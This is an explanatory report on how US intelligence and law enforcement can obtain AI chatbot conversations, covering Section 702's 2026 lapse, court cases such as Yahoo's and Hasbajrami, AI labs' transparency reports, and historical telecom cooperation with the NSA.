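Suppose Dana's employer ships goods through Elif, a Turkish citizen in Istanbul. Dana writes in emails to Elif that the invoices for one shipment look wrong, that she is afraid of losing her job, and that she has started taking something to sleep. Elif pastes the emails into ChatGPT and asks it to write a tactful reply in English.

The NSA is interested in one of Elif's other customers, a shipping line that may be evading sanctions. Nobody suspects Elif of anything, but her conversations might contain useful information about the line. An analyst records why she appears to be a foreigner abroad and what the agency hopes to learn. If OpenAI has a directive, the agency can send the company Elif's email address and obtain the chats in the matching account, which contain Dana's emails. Dana's own ChatGPT settings make no difference, because the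 copied emails are in Elif's account.

This is incidental collection. In its main test in an ordinary court, United States v. Hasbajrami (2019), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held that agencies lawfully collecting a foreigner's emails need no warrant for those that turn out to be exchanges with Americans. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) quotes the court as describing foreigners who "reasonably appear to constitute a potential threat to the United States". Elif does not appear to be a threat, so Dana could argue that the ruling does not cover her emails. The government would answer that the statute requires only a foreign-intelligence purpose, and that Elif was free to show Dana's emails to anyone.

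Pasting also makes it harder to apply the rules that protect Americans. An email comes with the sender's address, which helps an analyst notice that an American wrote it. But Elif may have pasted only the text, signed "D." The analyst could then read about Dana's sleeping pills without realising that she is American. A later search for her email address might miss the passage, but a search for her employer's name might find it.

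FBI agents who wanted only to prove invoice fraud could not search the Section 702 database for Dana. If they suspected that her employer was helping the shipping line evade sanctions, they might have a foreign-intelligence reason to search for her name. They would need internal approval, but not a judge's. The search would cover only the part of the NSA's collection that the FBI receives.

If prosecutors used the results against Dana, they would have to tell her that the evidence came from Section 702. Prosecutors have not always given this notice promptly. Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent US resident arrested in 2011, pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. He was already serving a 15-year sentence when the government disclosed that some of its evidence came from warrantless Section 702 surveillance.

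### How the law expired

The 2024 renewal ran until 20 April 2026. Congress extended it first to 30 April and then, through *S. 4465* (U.S. Congress, 2026), to 12 June. President Trump wanted a longer renewal without changes, while members of both parties wanted a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. In the spring, Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence director's office temporarily. Democratic support for renewal then collapsed, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

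On 11 June the House rejected another extension. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) noted that a lapse would be the law's first since Congress passed it in 2008. The repeal took effect the next day.

The surveillance continued after the lapse because Congress had planned for one. Under a transition clause quoted by the Congressional Research Service, any existing order, authorisation or directive "shall continue in effect until the date of the expiration" set for it. The Brennan Center gives 17 March 2026 as the date of the last court approval, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

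The approval remains classified, and what the public knows of it comes from lawmakers, congressional aides and the press. Significant opinions must become public within 180 days (The American Prospect, 2026). The intelligence director's office published the 2025 approval, with redactions, 178 days after the ruling (ODNI, 2025). For the March 2026 opinion, the 180 days ended in mid-September. EPIC requested the opinion in October and sued for it on 24 November.

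Some supporters of the programme had warned that it would "go dark" in June. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, was more careful in News From The States, accepting that there were safeguards but calling it dangerous to assume that everything would run smoothly. The main worry was that companies might stop cooperating because the law behind the directives had lapsed. They have little reason to do so, since the transition clause preserves both their immunity and their duty to comply, and the surveillance court can still hold a company in contempt.

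The law is less certain for an AI lab that had received no directive by 12 June. The lab could argue that the clause keeps existing directives in force but does not allow new ones. The government could reply that the year's authorisation also remained in force, along with the power to issue directives under it. A court would hear the dispute in secret, so the public might not know about it.

### Yahoo's challenge in 2007 and 2008

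Yahoo once tried to use the expiry of a surveillance law to resist a directive. In August 2007, Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary forerunner of Section 702, and the government sent directives to Yahoo that autumn. Yahoo refused to comply, arguing that warrantless surveillance of its users would violate the Fourth Amendment. In November, the government asked the surveillance court to compel it.

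The Act expired in February 2008, before the court had ruled, and Congress did not pass Section 702 until July. The court therefore also had to decide whether it could still enforce a directive issued under an expired law. The Act had a transition clause, under which directives "shall remain in effect until their expiration". Judge Reggie Walton held in April that the clause preserved both the directives and the court's power to enforce them. He also rejected Yahoo's constitutional argument and ordered the company to comply.

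Yahoo appealed and asked to wait for the outcome before handing anything over. The courts refused, and the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo complied that May, while its appeal continued.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals from the surveillance court, ruled against Yahoo in August 2008. It let the company argue on behalf of its users, who could not object to surveillance they did not know about. But it found that foreign-intelligence surveillance of this kind needed no warrant, because its purpose went well beyond ordinary law enforcement and the agencies would probably have lost time-sensitive information while waiting for warrants. The judges also thought the government had enough safeguards to make the surveillance reasonable.

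They upheld the order without discussing whether the directives remained valid after the Act expired, so Walton's is the only ruling in the case on that question. It is still a strong precedent for the government. Congress has since made the transition clause more explicit, so a lab that stopped complying in 2026 would have a weaker argument than Yahoo had.

The court left Yahoo's name out of the redacted opinion it published in 2009. Yahoo could not confirm its role until 2013, and most of the case file was released in 2014. The company therefore spent heavily on a legal fight that earned it no credit with customers at the time. An AI lab with the government as a large customer or shareholder would have even less reason to start such a fight.

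### If Congress does nothing before March 2027

Once the current approval runs out, the agencies would generally need an individual court order under Title I of FISA for each target. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The agency's application must identify or describe the target, state what kind of communications it wants and for how long, and propose limits on collecting Americans' information.

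The NSA could not get such an order for Elif, who works for a shipping agent and is useful only because of the people she talks to. Many of the other 349,823 targets are presumably in the same position, and even for those who qualify, nobody could prepare that many applications in a year. Title I has an exception that lets the attorney general approve surveillance without a court, but it covers such things as communication lines that only foreign powers use, and does not extend to consumer chatbots.

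The Congressional Research Service expects the agencies would probably also need individual orders to search for information about Americans in messages they had already collected. Six days before the lapse, Grassley and Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies look for other means of collection and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. But an executive order cannot by itself give the surveillance court new powers or make a company hand over its users' chats.

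### Should searches about Americans need a warrant?

Defenders of Section 702 see no reason for a judge to approve each search of the messages, because the government already holds them lawfully. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence adds that agencies often search for an American's name as the first step in assessing a threat, before they could show probable cause. FBI Director Kash Patel testified that a warrant requirement would not work "in real time". Officials also say that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026).

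That figure shows the value of watching foreigners, which a warrant requirement would not stop. There is much less evidence that searches about Americans are valuable. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2023 that the FBI had offered little justification for the nearly 5 million such searches it ran between 2019 and 2022. James and Goitein say the searches helped in only a handful of cases, and that the FBI could apparently have obtained a warrant, asked for consent or relied on an emergency exception in those cases.

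The best argument for a warrant is the FBI's record under its own rules. Its agents improperly searched Section 702 data for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a political campaign. From 2018 to 2024 the law required a warrant in a small group of criminal investigations, but the FBI ran dozens of searches in that group without ever getting one.

Defenders reply that the abuses led to reforms, and the official count of FBI searches about Americans did fall from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024. It then rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025, which the intelligence director's office described as a slight increase. These totals are also incomplete because the FBI did not count the use of filtering tools that let analysts narrow a foreign target's messages to those involving a particular American.

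The surveillance court reportedly decided in March 2026 that using a filter this way is a search about an American and has to follow the same rules. Nextgov/FCW could not confirm that account, but it obtained talking points in which the government acknowledged that the court had found possible "deficiencies" (*Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse*, 2026). Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator from Illinois, said in April that the administration was appealing. The administration has also closed the FBI office that audited compliance and dismissed the watchdog board's three Democratic appointees. Internal approval now protects Americans less because fewer people check whether anyone sought it.

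Courts disagree about whether the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to search the Section 702 database. In 2019 the Second Circuit sent Hasbajrami's case back to the trial court, suggesting that searching the database was a separate Fourth Amendment event. In December 2024 the trial judge held that such searches presumptively need a warrant. The government relied on the foreign-intelligence exception from Yahoo's case, but the searches had taken place over many months, and the judge found it "inconceivable" that getting a warrant would have frustrated them. The judge still allowed the evidence under the good-faith exception, and the case was on appeal again in March 2026. The surveillance court had reached the opposite conclusion about warrants in 2024. Because it approves the agencies' rules, its view governs their daily practice.

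### S. 3893 and the defence bill

Lee and Durbin, with one more senator from each party, introduced the main compromise on 23 February 2026, according to U.S. Congress' *Security And Freedom Enhancement Act of 2026* (2026). The bill, S. 3893, would renew Section 702 for a limited period; Lee's office said two years, and Durbin later said three. An agency could still search for an American's name and learn whether there were any results. It would need a warrant or a Title I order to read the contents, except in an emergency, with the person's consent, or for certain cybersecurity searches.

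This answers part of the government's objection, because analysts could rule people out without going to court. It does not help them when a search produces a result and they lack the evidence needed to read it, which is when reformers want a judge involved.

The bill would protect Dana only partly. An agent who searched for her name would need a court order to read the emails in Elif's chat, but an analyst studying Elif could read them without one, because the bill requires no warrant for searches of foreigners' communications.

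S. 3893 would also narrow the 2024 provider definition and restrict agencies' purchases of Americans' data from brokers. The narrower definition might exclude a landlord or a church, but probably not an AI lab, which would still fall under the older categories if its assistant is a communication or computing service. The rival *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026) would repeal the expanded definition. It would also require the government to convince the surveillance court that the technical help it wants from a company is necessary and narrowly tailored, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Mike Lee. This requirement could matter if an agency wanted a lab to build a tool for searching chats by subject.

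Neither bill has become law. After the Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, supporters of a renewal without a warrant requirement tried to get one passed before the new Congress met. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House had approved its version of that bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*.

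Some Democrats also wanted a quick renewal. Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, said a renewal in early 2027 would produce "a very different 702", according to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). Himes meant this as a reason to act at once, but reformers saw it as a reason to wait. The campaign group Demand Progress and 26 others asked congressional leaders on 12 November to keep the renewal out of the defence bill (*Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). A warrant amendment had failed in the House by a single vote in 2024, so they had good reason to expect a better result from the new Congress.

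The attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA told Congress that delay would put lives at risk. But collection can continue until March, so it is hard to explain why the renewal could not wait for a separate vote in January. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include the renewal, and Congress had not restored the law by 4 December.

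### Users outside the United States

Elif has some protection in an ordinary criminal case. The SCA's ban on disclosing content does not depend on the user's nationality. In Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft (2011), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit applied the ban to a foreign citizen's emails on servers in the United States. If the Act covers chatbots, OpenAI cannot simply give her conversations to the FBI. She probably cannot rely on Chatrie, however, because the Supreme Court held in United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez (1990) that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to a search of a foreigner's property abroad.

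A chatbot user who isn't American has much less protection from US intelligence agencies. The agencies must have a foreign-intelligence purpose, but most of the rules about keeping and searching data exist to protect Americans. President Biden's Executive Order 14086 of 2022 added some protection for everyone else. It limited collection to listed purposes and to what was proportionate, and it let people from approved countries, mainly in Europe, complain to a special review court. The court does not tell them whether the agencies watched them, and a president can withdraw the order without asking Congress.

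Foreign users would therefore be better off if Section 702 stayed expired than if Congress reformed it. S. 3893 would leave their protections unchanged, but without Section 702, the agencies would need probable cause under Title I from March 2027 to order a US company to hand over their messages.

The agencies would still have Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981 and which covers most foreign surveillance outside FISA. It allows them to intercept communications abroad, tap foreign cables and break into computers overseas without a court order or a company's help. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showed that the NSA and its British counterpart had been copying the traffic that Google and Yahoo each sent between their own data centres abroad. The companies had not known about the copying, and began encrypting those links.

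Tapping the cable between Elif and OpenAI would yield mostly unreadable text, because her chats are encrypted in transit. The NSA would learn more by breaking into her laptop, where the chats are decrypted. Extracting them from OpenAI's servers in the United States, however, would generally fall under FISA.

The June repeal also removed neighbouring sections of FISA that required agencies to get a court order before targeting Americans abroad. Executive Order 12333 still requires the attorney general to find probable cause that the American is an agent of a foreign power, but the attorney general works for the president and is not a judge.

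The order cannot force a lab to cooperate, but a lab might choose to. Under a clause in the federal wiretap law, the SCA does not affect the government's acquisition of foreign intelligence from "international or foreign communications", as long as the government uses no "electronic surveillance" as FISA defines it. Read broadly, the clause would let a company volunteer foreign users' chats that the SCA otherwise forbids it to disclose. No court is known to have decided whether the clause goes that far, and Elif would be unlikely to find out that a company had relied on it.

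## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's transparency reports show

Elif would probably never learn that an agency had obtained her chats, and Dana would not learn of a demand for hers if a court had forbidden OpenAI to tell her. The public has to rely on transparency reports, in which providers including OpenAI and Anthropic state how many government demands they received over a period and how they responded.

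### OpenAI's counts since 2024

OpenAI reports separate counts of content requests, non-content requests and emergency requests. In an emergency request, the police ask the company to disclose data voluntarily because someone may die or be seriously hurt.

The table leaves out the first half of 2025. For 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives only the number of requests received.

| Half-year | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
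|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 8; data disclosed in 6 (11 accounts) | 29; data disclosed in 18 (49 accounts) | 0 |
| July–December 2024 | 13; data disclosed in 10 (17 accounts) | 57; data disclosed in 43 (114 accounts) | 1; data disclosed in 1 (1 account) |
| July–December 2025 | 75; data disclosed in 62 (84 accounts) | 224; data disclosed in 146 (307 accounts) | 10; data disclosed in 1 (1 account) |
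| January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |

OpenAI received 37 requests of all types in the first half of 2024 and 794 in the first half of 2026. ChatGPT gained many users in between, which must explain part of the rise. Investigators may also have learned from the press that they could request user data. Forbes reported the Maine warrant in October 2025, and non-content requests nearly tripled in the following half-year. The timing is consistent with an effect of publicity, but the counts don't show how much of the increase came from publicity and how much from more people using ChatGPT.

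In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in 83% of content requests, 65% of non-content requests and 10% of emergency requests. The rate may be higher for content, the more private data, than for non-content because a judge has already approved the warrant, and investigators who apply for one often know which account they want. A subpoena takes little effort to send, so an agency may try one on an email address that turns out to have no ChatGPT account.

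These percentages are a poor measure of how hard OpenAI resists these requests. OpenAI does not explain why 13 of the 75 content requests produced nothing. It may have rejected them, the police may have withdrawn them, or the users may have deleted their chats. If OpenAI persuaded the police to accept one day of conversations instead of a year's, that would presumably still count as a disclosure. Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs* says that Google counts any request that produced some information. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* lists rejections separately. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft rejected 20.6% of police requests for consumer data and found no data for another 13%.

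The emergency requests show more about OpenAI's own choices, because it can refuse them without going to court. It disclosed data in response to only one of ten. This suggests that OpenAI does not hand over chats whenever an officer calls a case urgent, but ten requests are too few to establish a pattern, and some may have named people who had no account. OpenAI now calls these "formal" emergency requests, a word it did not use in its report for late 2024, so the count might not include a police officer's phone call.

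### Anthropic's smaller numbers

Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received two content requests covering eight accounts and provided data for both. It also received 20 non-content requests covering 55 accounts and provided data for seven of the requests. It received no emergency requests. In the second half of 2024, it had received one non-content request, for which it provided no data, and it reported no requests in any category for the first half of 2025.

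Anthropic also received seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts, in late 2025. Agencies that ask a company to preserve data usually intend to follow up with a subpoena or warrant. OpenAI does not publish a figure for preservation requests. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* page, updated on 23 July 2026, has figures for early 2026 on banned accounts and child safety, but its latest report on government requests covers late 2025.

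Anthropic reported two content requests and OpenAI reported 75, but this difference does not show that Claude's users are safer from the police. ChatGPT has many more users. Anthropic also encourages agencies to ask its customers for data directly, and when the customer is a business, Anthropic's count excludes demands sent straight to the employer. The account numbers are not comparable either, because Anthropic counts the accounts that agencies asked about, while OpenAI counts those whose data it disclosed.

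### How this compares with Google, Microsoft and Meta

Governments send the older technology companies far more requests for user data. Google received 236,520 requests about 510,794 accounts in the first half of 2024, according to its *Global requests for user information*, and disclosed at least some data in response to 82% of the requests. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* reports 374,516 requests for the first half of 2025, including 81,064 from the United States. Microsoft received 27,412 requests for consumer data in the second half of 2025, of which 5,587 came from US law enforcement. It disclosed content in response to about 5% of the 27,412 requests, or roughly 1,400. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 content requests during the same months.

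Government requests to Google increased about nineteenfold in the 14 and a half years to mid-2024, from 12,539 in the second half of 2009. Requests to OpenAI for content increased eighteenfold in two years, from eight. Such fast growth is much easier from a small base, but it does suggest that requests for chat logs are becoming routine.

Google, Microsoft and Meta also have AI assistants, but their totals for government requests do not separate these from email, social media or file storage. Google counts a warrant for someone's Gemini conversations in the same total as a warrant for a Gmail inbox. The number of chat logs that governments obtain from all assistants is therefore unknown, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's counts are a minimum.

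### The bands for secret orders

These totals exclude national-security demands, which US law requires companies to report separately. U.S. Code's *Title 50* contains the rules in section 1874. A company under a gag order about such demands may publish their number, but only in one of four forms:

| Frequency | What the company reports | Width of each band | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-yearly | Separate counts of national security letters, FISA content orders and FISA non-content orders | 1,000 | At least 180 days for FISA orders |
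| Half-yearly | The same separate counts | 500 | At least 180 days for FISA orders |
| Half-yearly | One combined total | 250 | None; covers the previous 180 days |
| Yearly | One combined total | 100 | At least one year |

In each form, the company can also give a band for the number of "customer selectors" (identifiers such as email addresses) targeted. OpenAI uses the third form and reported 0–249 demands affecting 0–249 accounts for the second half of 2025. Anthropic uses the fourth and reported 0–99 demands targeting 0–99 accounts for 2024. Because the lowest band always includes zero, Anthropic's figure would be the same whether it had received no secret demands or 99.

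A company that has never received a secret demand is under no gag order and can say it has received none. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, reports "None" for most half-years since 2010 and gives a band for the few others. Anthropic's use of a band is only weak evidence that it has received a demand. A company that reported "none" one year and "0–99" the next would in effect reveal that an order had arrived, so a cautious lawyer would advise using the band from the start.

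If secret demands affected at most 249 OpenAI accounts in late 2025, the top of the reported band, the agencies were not using Section 702 to read ChatGPT conversations on a large scale. That many accounts would be less than 0.1% of the estimated number of Section 702 targets that year. But this conclusion depends on how OpenAI counts. Microsoft includes orders that were active during the period, even if they arrived earlier, whereas OpenAI refers only to those it "received". If OpenAI had received a directive in 2024 and the agencies kept adding accounts to it, some of those accounts might be missing from the late 2025 figure.

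The number of orders is much less informative than the number of accounts. Microsoft received between 0 and 499 FISA orders for content in the first half of 2025, and they affected between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts, an average of at least 67 per order. Some people have several accounts, so fewer people were targets than the account figure suggests. But the figure also leaves out the people who wrote to those targets. If the NSA obtained Elif's chats, OpenAI would count one account and would not count Dana, whose emails Elif had pasted into the chats.

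Under the two most detailed forms of reporting, a company must also leave its first FISA order for a new product or service out of its reports for 540 days. Microsoft uses one of these forms, with bands of 500, so a first order for its Copilot assistant could be missing for about a year and a half, unless Copilot counts as a new version of an existing product.

### Gag orders and Twitter's lawsuit

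The FBI can forbid the recipient of a national security letter to reveal it if a senior official certifies that disclosure might endanger national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's life. The recipient can ask a court to review the ban. FISA orders generally require secrecy too. Before 2014, the government treated even the total number of secret demands a company received as classified. After Edward Snowden's leaks, it let companies report the number in bands, which Congress wrote into law in 2015.

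In April 2014 Twitter sent the FBI a draft report on the demands it had received in the second half of 2013. It wanted to publish exact numbers, including zero where that was true, or at least narrower bands such as 1–24. The FBI replied that this information was classified. Twitter could say that the demands affected only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of its users, but could not give the numbers.

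Twitter sued that October and eventually lost in the Ninth Circuit, in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (Bress and VanDyke, 2023). Judge Bress applied strict scrutiny, a First Amendment test that requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. He found that the FBI had met it because exact figures could show foreign adversaries which services the government was and wasn't watching. He relied mainly on classified FBI statements that Twitter's lawyer could not read, despite having passed a background check. Judge VanDyke agreed with the result but thought the unclassified evidence was enough. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 8 January 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*, which uses the company's new name.

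The government's argument makes some sense for current figures. If Anthropic could announce that it had received no secret demands, a spy might choose Claude over ChatGPT. The argument is less persuasive for figures from 2013, which were more than nine years old when the court ruled, though the trial judge had accepted that even old totals could do harm. EFF urged the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling, warning that its reasoning could let officials silence a crime witness or a victim of police misconduct. Those examples go well beyond the facts of the case, which concerned classified information, but the worry has some basis because the Ninth Circuit also wrote more generally about information passed on confidentially in a legitimate government process.

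Gag orders are common in ordinary criminal cases as well. In the first half of 2025, 77.3% of the US requests that Meta received came with an order not to tell the user. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes its own percentage. If their percentages are similar, their promise to notify users helps only a minority of the people whose data the government seeks.

### What the counts leave out

The counts cover only government demands to the provider, so they leave out tips that a company sends on its own initiative, searches of a suspect's phone, purchases from data brokers, and a government employer's access to its staff's business accounts.

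OpenAI also handles subpoenas from private litigants through a separate process, described in its instructions for lawyers (OpenAI, 2026). Its count of government requests does not include the demand for the 20 million logs it had to produce in the copyright suits.

The counts could also leave out voluntary help to the intelligence agencies. Microsoft promises to refuse a request under Executive Order 12333 to volunteer personal data. OpenAI has a broader policy with much the same effect. The company answers government requests only in an emergency or on valid legal process consistent with international human rights norms. Readers cannot check either commitment against the published totals.

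The number of requests also doesn't show how many people each one affects. The Maine warrant is presumably one of OpenAI's 75 content requests for late 2025, but the total doesn't show that it started from a prompt. Google leaves accounts out of its count if a request identified them by "other criteria" instead of naming them, which could exclude many of the people affected by a reverse warrant.

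OpenAI's account figures allow a rough check on whether it handed over lists of everyone who had asked about a particular subject. It disclosed data from 84 accounts in response to 62 content requests. If each request produced at least one account that no other request did, no single request can have produced more than 23 accounts. The same reasoning gives a maximum of 162 accounts for a single non-content request. A list of everyone in Ohio who had asked about false invoices might well exceed those limits, so OpenAI probably did not hand over many such lists in late 2025, unless it leaves the accounts on them out of its figures, as Google does. Without account figures for 2026, nobody can repeat the check for the half-year with the most requests.

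### Which figures would change if the government owned shares?

If the federal government bought part of OpenAI, and OpenAI became more willing to give it users' data, the number of requests would be a poor way to detect the change. That number was already rising steeply, and it might fall if officials found they could get what they wanted by asking informally.

The percentage of requests that lead to disclosure would be more useful, but OpenAI does not report requests from federal agencies separately from those of state police or foreign governments. For example, if 40 of the 146 content requests it received in early 2026 came from federal agencies, and it began disclosing data in all 40 while treating the rest as before, its overall disclosure rate would rise from 83% to about 87%. With so few requests, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

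A change would probably show up sooner in decisions where OpenAI has the most discretion, such as whether to grant emergency requests. If it granted one in ten such requests before the government invested and 20 of 28 afterward, chance would be an unlikely explanation, though the police might have had more real emergencies. The number of referrals OpenAI makes on its own initiative would be at least as revealing, but OpenAI would have to start publishing it before the investment to allow a comparison.

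Apple's reporting is a better model for the other requests. It counts those Apple challenged or rejected and breaks down US requests by type of legal process. If OpenAI did the same and also listed federal agencies separately, readers could see whether it had stopped challenging federal demands or had begun accepting subpoenas for conversations. They still couldn't see whether an official had persuaded the company to keep deleted chats longer, because that might not change the number of warrants.

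OpenAI would also still decide what to publish and when. Section 1874 permits companies to report secret demands but does not require them to. Delays can have ordinary causes. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta postponed its request figures for late 2025 by half a year because it was changing its reporting schedule. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish a delay like that from one that a government shareholder had requested.

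The same section lets the government and a company agree to report secret demands in some other form. A government that wanted to reassure users about its shareholding could therefore let OpenAI publish the exact number of demands without Congress changing the law.

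## Communications companies that worked with, or belonged to, intelligence agencies

Published counts might never show whether a government shareholding had made a provider more willing to hand over chats. Past cases are better evidence, because three secret ties between communications companies and intelligence agencies later became public in detail. American telegraph companies gave the government their customers' telegrams from 1945 to 1975. AT&T gave the NSA access to calls and emails after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to other governments.

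### Telegrams without warrants

During the Second World War, censorship laws gave the American military access to all international telegrams. The Army wanted to keep part of that access in peacetime. On 18 August 1945 it sent two men to New York to ask ITT, RCA and Western Union, which carried most of the traffic, to let it copy foreign governments' telegrams. The main record of what followed is *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, which the Senate's Church Committee published in 1976.

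Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 forbade anyone who helped transmit a telegram to divulge its contents. The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part in the Army's plan to copy telegrams, and an official at ITT "very definitely and finally refused". Western Union agreed, unless the attorney general ruled the copying illegal. Army representatives then went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company holding out. ITT's president gave in, provided that the attorney general found nothing illegal in the plan. RCA's president also wanted to hear from the attorney general first.

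All three companies were taking part by October. The committee found no document showing that Attorney General Tom Clark had given the companies the assurance they wanted, and the companies kept asking for it. In December 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal promised ITT and RCA, on President Truman's behalf, that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The next June his office asked Congress to relax section 605. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the change, though not unanimously, and the Defense Department dropped it to avoid a debate on the Senate floor. Forrestal's successor renewed the promises in 1949. The companies apparently never asked again, and the programme, codenamed SHAMROCK, ran for another 26 years.

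These promises made prosecution unlikely while the same officials were in office, but they did not make the copying legal. By the time the committee questioned the companies, the managers handling the telegrams had inherited the arrangement and assumed that someone had approved it properly. In 1968 a vice-president of Western Union International found the NSA's microfilm machine in the company's transmission room. When the company asked the NSA's courier about it, he said he was from the Defense Department and did not know the basis for the arrangement. The company continued to give the NSA telegrams addressed to one foreign country until 1972.

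### From foreign governments to Americans

The NSA took over SHAMROCK in 1952. The program's stated purpose was to obtain the enciphered telegrams of foreign targets. At first people sorted the messages by hand, which made selecting them by subject impractical. RCA began storing telegrams on magnetic tape in the early 1960s, and by 1964 the NSA could sort RCA's messages by computer. Couriers borrowed the tapes, had them copied and usually returned them the same day. From 1966 the tapes were copied in a Manhattan office that the CIA had rented while posing as a television-tape company.

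Other agencies were giving the NSA "watch lists" of Americans, including people active in the civil rights and antiwar movements. The NSA could now use computers to find their telegrams too. If Dana had cabled Elif in Istanbul in 1970, RCA or ITT would probably have given the NSA a copy, and an analyst could have read it if Dana's name was on a list. In the programme's last two or three years, analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

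The NSA didn't tell the companies that it was reading Americans' messages, and they didn't ask. The companies' 1945 agreement concerned foreign governments, but it gave the NSA a supply of data that it could search for other purposes with better computers. An AI lab that let an agency search its chat logs for one narrow purpose would take a similar risk, especially if nobody reviewed the arrangement later.

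The NSA and the companies both denied that the companies had received money or favours in return. If that is true, an agency can get this kind of help without having a contract with a company or owning shares in it.

### Exposure and the 1978 surveillance law

Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK in May 1975. The NSA said this was because the programme had stopped producing much of value and exposure had become more likely. That month the Church Committee received a file of roughly 800 pages in which CIA employees described possible abuses. Snider, the committee's investigator, recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that the file briefly mentioned a New York office for copying telegrams. The NSA did not brief him until after a newspaper leak that August.

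President Ford telephoned senators to ask them to keep the findings secret, and Attorney General Edward Levi objected especially to naming the companies. The committee voted, largely along party lines, to publish anyway. Church read the report aloud on 6 November 1975. Customers later sued the companies.

Louis Tordella, the NSA's former deputy director, had warned that exposure would, for years, discourage other companies from helping. Snider, who had also wanted to leave the names out, later concluded that companies had kept cooperating, with more lawyers involved and agreements in writing. In a March 2009 draft report, the NSA Inspector General counted relationships with more than 100 US companies.

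The Church Committee thought that taking Americans' telegrams without warrants appeared to violate the Fourth Amendment. It was less sure that this violated section 605, because Congress had amended that section in 1968 and the amendment's effect on foreign-intelligence work was unclear. The NSA's general counsel believed that no statute limited the agency's interception work. The committee called for a law to define and control that work. According to Democracy Now!, the committee's investigation led Congress to pass FISA in 1978.

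### The requests to companies after 2001

On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush authorised a new warrantless surveillance programme, although FISA still required a court order. It let the NSA collect the contents of suspected terrorists' calls and emails if one end was abroad, along with bulk records of who had contacted whom.

The NSA Inspector General identified the companies only by letter. Companies A and B had contacted the NSA before the authorisation to ask "what can we do to help?" When NSA staff approached them and Company C that October, all three agreed. The NSA told companies that taking part was voluntary. It sent 147 letters to five of them between 2001 and 2006, explaining that the president had authorised their help and, in most cases, that the attorney general had found it lawful.

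Those letters served the same purpose as Forrestal's promises. Alberto Gonzales, a former attorney general, told the Offices of Inspectors General (2009) that it was important for the companies' staff to know the attorney general had approved the programme. In March 2004 Justice Department lawyers concluded that federal statutes prohibited the bulk collection of internet metadata (non-content data about messages). The White House counsel approved the programme in the attorney general's place, and the NSA told the companies so in its next letters. The NSA continued the collection for about two weeks, then stopped it on the president's orders. That July a surveillance court order gave the agency essentially the same power.

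Some companies did refuse:

- Company E's chief executive agreed to provide call records, but its general counsel decided against it.
- Company F asked for a letter from the attorney general certifying that the programme was legal, and in the end stayed out because it feared liability.
- Company G's general counsel wanted to consult outside lawyers. The NSA dropped the request because it did not want to tell more people about the programme.

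Company C took part but later demanded that the attorney general provide a written opinion and an order to comply. It received a letter in August 2003. After the New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005, one provider asked for a court order before it would continue supplying call records. The surveillance court issued one in May 2006.

Like Yahoo, which fought its directives in 2007 and 2008, these companies had lawyers willing to question the government. Their concern about lawsuits protected customers who did not know about the requests. The inspector general's draft mentions no retaliation against the companies that refused, though the government might have retaliated without the NSA recording it.

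### AT&T's cooperation and the San Francisco room

In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, described a secret room he had seen three years earlier in a company building in San Francisco. He said the NSA had installed equipment there, and that a splitter on AT&T's fibre-optic cables sent a copy of the internet traffic to the room. Internet companies carry data for one another, so some of that traffic belonged to other companies' customers, and changing providers would not necessarily have protected anyone.

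In August 2015, ProPublica and the New York Times published further evidence from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, in an article that Scientific American reproduced as *NSA Spying Relies on AT&T's "Extreme Willingness to Help"*. The documents called the NSA's partner Fairview, but the reporters identified it as AT&T from details such as the repair date of a cable damaged in Japan's 2011 earthquake. Former intelligence officials confirmed this. The market shares that the inspector general gave for Companies A and B also matched those of AT&T and of MCI, which later became part of Verizon.

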